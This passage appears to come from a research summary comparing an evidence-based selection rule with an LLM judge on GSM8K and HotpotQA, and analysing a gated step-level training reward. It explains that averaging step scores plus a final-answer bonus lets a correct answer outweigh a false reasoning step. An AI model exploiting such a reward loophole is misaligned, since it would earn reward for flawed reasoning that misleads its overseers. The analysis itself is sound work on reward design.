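On GSM8K, the rule scored 58.2% and the judge 56.8%. This difference of seven questions is not statistically significant (p = 0.14), with a 95% interval from 0.2 points worse to 3.0 points better. The improvement over the majority answer is significant (p = 0.036), but it comes from solving the problems again, not from restraining the judge.

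On HotpotQA, the real test of the evidence rule, the rule got five more questions right than the judge out of 300 (p = 0.06). On the 30 further questions, the judge's favourite was correct three times and the rule's choice eight times. The rule kept the majority answer on 22 of these questions, let the judge overrule it on four and used a repair on four. It never replaced a correct majority answer with a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to limiting the judge's authority, but the repairs also added answers that the judge alone could not choose.

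A similar rule did not help when the researchers used it as a training reward. The rule scored each step of the reasoning on seven qualities, including logic and factual support. If either of those two scores was below 0.5, the step's reward was the lower one. Otherwise, the reward was a weighted average of all seven scores. The model trained with this reward was no more accurate on new questions than one trained without these scores.

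The full reward again let good steps make up for bad ones, because it averaged the step scores. It also added up to 3 points for a correct final answer. In a five-step solution, lowering one step from 0.9 to 0.1 reduced the reward by only 0.16, so a correct final answer could easily make up for a false step. The researchers trained with only one random seed, and accuracy fluctuated a lot during training, so they could also have missed a small benefit. Gating can help in training, as grouped criteria did for the medical answers, but gating individual steps does little if the reward then averages their scores.
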